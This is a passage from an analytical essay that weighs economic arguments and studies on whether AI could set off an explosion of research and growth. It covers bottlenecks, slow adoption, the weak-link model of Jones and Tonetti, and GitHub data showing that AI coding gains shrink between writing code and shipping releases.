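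More efficient learning can't help when there is nothing to learn from. Reed doesn't think simulations will fill the gap either, because automated researchers couldn't tell whether the simulations were right. To find out if a new model designs better military drones, somebody has to build the drones and see which ones crash. Even in programming, where scoring is relatively easy, he says the software's maintainers would reject almost half the solutions that an automatic grader accepts on a popular test. And some information doesn't exist until a product goes on sale, because customers don't know beforehand how they will react to it.

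The obvious reply is that AI systems don't have to know everything before they are deployed, as long as they can learn quickly afterwards. Reed answers that researchers couldn't develop such a learning method without a wide range of real problems to test it on. This is the weakest part of his case. As MacAskill and Moorhouse point out, evolution never selected human brains for science, and we do science with a general ability to reason that developed for other purposes. Perhaps a learning method tested on programming, mathematics and games would transfer to new problems as well as our reasoning did, although our ancestors had the whole natural world to practise on.

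His argument counts much more strongly against a sudden, secret leap to superintelligence than against a singularity. Thousands of copies of a system could work for different companies and share what they learned far better than any human workforce can. Reed suggests that AI companies may take over one industry after another to get the experience their models need, and he doubts that the world will look remotely normal in 50 years. Trammell and Korinek also take seriously the possibility that even many virtual Einsteins would need information that only the wider economy can supply. In that case, AI could improve only as fast as people and companies put it to use.

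### Waiting for everyone else

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that the transformation would be slow. They distinguish between inventing an AI method, turning it into useful products, and getting organisations to adopt and adapt to those products. A breakthrough can speed up invention without doing much for the other two. For example, factories gained little at first from replacing steam engines with electric motors. The large gains came decades later, after owners had redesigned the buildings and the work around electricity. Narayanan and Kapoor expect the spread of AI to be limited in a similar way by how fast people and organisations can change, especially where mistakes are dangerous.

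Many examples from government support this view. According to MacAskill and Moorhouse, the US committee that considered Pfizer's COVID vaccine for emergency use met almost a month after the company announced its trial results, possibly because the regulator has to give 15 days' notice of such meetings. Officials were trying to hurry at the time.

However, a sufficiently capable AI system might redesign the factory, which an electric motor couldn't do. Such a system might also make adoption by existing companies less important. Reed mentions the idea that new, fully automated firms will displace workers sooner than established firms will. The new firms would have no old habits to change, though they would still need customers, building permits and a legal system. MacAskill and Moorhouse add that a few permissive countries might be enough, because a country that let its industry grow as fast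 as possible could soon have most of the world's industry.

Whether AI continues to spread slowly therefore depends on what it can do. The slow spread of electricity is a good precedent for tools that people have to learn to use, but a much weaker one for machines that could run a company themselves.

### The weakest link

Some economists doubt that an explosion would come soon even if companies adopted AI immediately. They think of production as a chain of essential tasks, in which the tasks done worst or most slowly hold back the rest. Amdahl's law is the extreme case of this view.

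Charles Jones, whose equation for research the modellers of AI progress have borrowed, worked out the consequences with Christopher Tonetti. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, ask what would happen if machines became infinitely productive at some tasks and nothing else changed. If those tasks account for a share s of the economy and the elasticity of substitution between tasks is σ, output rises by a factor of

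(1 / (1 − s))^(σ / (1 − σ))

| σ | Gain from automating software (2% of the economy) | Gain from automating cognitive work (a third of the economy) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.9% | 19% |
| 0.5 | 2% | 50% |
| 0.75 | 6% | 240% |
| 1 | Unlimited | Unlimited |

Jones and Tonetti assume an elasticity of substitution between tasks of 0.3, which means that doing more of one task does little to make up for a shortage of another. On that assumption, free and unlimited thinking of every kind would make the economy only about a fifth larger, because people would still have to build houses and look after patients. Even if machines became infinitely good at 95 per cent of all tasks, output would rise by a factor of only 3.6.

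They also simulate a future in which automation and research speed each other up. If AI continues the pattern of American business since 1950, economic growth rises from 2 per cent a year to just 2.5 per cent by 2075. If machines in every industry improve as quickly as they have in the computer industry, growth approaches 10 per cent by 2040, and income becomes infinite shortly before 2060 unless people are always needed for some essential tasks.

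The weak-link model allows an explosion, and in the fast scenario it produces one within the lifetime of most people alive today. Its figures are quite rough, however. To measure past automation, Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT to estimate how far each task on a long list had been automated in different years, a method they call "heroic".

Critics mostly object to the assumption that the future will resemble the past. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, points out that new ideas in the model improve every task in a fixed pattern, whereas real companies would aim their research at the bottlenecks, where profits would be highest. The model also has no special role for AI that improves AI, and no digital workers whose numbers can grow much faster than the human population. Coey admits that these changes are far easier to suggest than to model. Bayesian Investor's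 *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) puts growth at 30 per cent or more by 2040, largely because its author expects automation sooner than Jones does.

These objections concern how long the weak links will last, which we can't infer from the value of σ. They don't refute the logic of weak links itself. The model is most convincing as an argument against an explosion confined to cognitive work, since a lack of capable robots would then hold everything up, and much less convincing against an AI boom that also produces the robots.

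### More code, but few more products

Software is a good place to look for weak links because AI already writes so much of the code. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share their work. They compared developers who started using AI tools with similarly active developers from a year earlier. The table shows output with all the tools together, from autocomplete to agents that work alone.

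| Stage | Output compared with no AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

The gain shrinks at every stage from writing code to releasing a product. Demirer and colleagues attribute this to the continued need for people to review, test and approve the work. They estimate an elasticity of 0.25 between AI output and human effort, close to the 0.3 that Jones and Tonetti assume for the economy.

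The benefit to users may be smaller still. The number of new apps has risen since 2025, but across four large app marketplaces, total use of new apps in their first three months has not. Either many of the new apps are poor, or people take time to find the good ones.

The study leaves out software that companies write for their own use, which could have improved a great deal. Its figure for releases also excludes any effect from the most independent agents. Eastwood reports in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* that the researchers didn't estimate this effect because these agents can't release software directly. So part of the gap reflects what people allow AI to do, and a company could quickly change that rule if it trusted the agents enough.

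### What early data can tell us

These results are good evidence that counting lines of code greatly exaggerates what AI has achieved so far, but much weaker evidence about what more capable systems could achieve. Suppose that coding and reviewing each account for half the cost of a product, with an elasticity of 0.25 between them. If AI makes coding infinitely fast, output rises by only 26 per cent. If AI then makes reviewing ten times faster, output rises a further tenfold. The low elasticity keeps gains small while people remain the bottleneck, but makes them very large once the bottleneck is removed. Small early gains therefore don't show that later gains will be small.

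National statistics have a similar limitation. Trammell and Korinek find no sign of an approaching explosion in them, since growth isn't rising and information technology isn't taking a rapidly increasing share of investment. They argue that sudden change is still possible, because an explosion that begins with automated research would give little warning in economic data. They are right, but the lack of warning signs isn't evidence for their scenario either.

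An industrial explosion should be easier to see coming, since robots and factories take time to build and someone has to pay for them in advance. Trammell and Korinek report that the supply chains for robots and computer equipment show little evidence of one either. This is a good reason to doubt that an industrial explosion is about to start, but not that AI research could accelerate.

### A break without a boom

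AI could also transform the world without speeding up economic growth. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, observes that weak links delay the benefits of AI but may hasten its dangers. Nearly every link in a chain must be strengthened before it can carry more weight, but damage to one link is enough to break it. An AI system that was superhuman only at software could still help a criminal attack the financial system.

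Faster technology would also leave leaders less time to respond. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the Cuban Missile Crisis negotiations, believed that the US government would have chosen a much riskier course if it had had to decide within 24 hours.

A single cyberattack would be a disaster, but it would not be a singularity. Rapid progress in a few fields could still break the continuity of history if it kept producing new threats before people had dealt with the last ones. This could happen long before robots can do physical work such as building houses.
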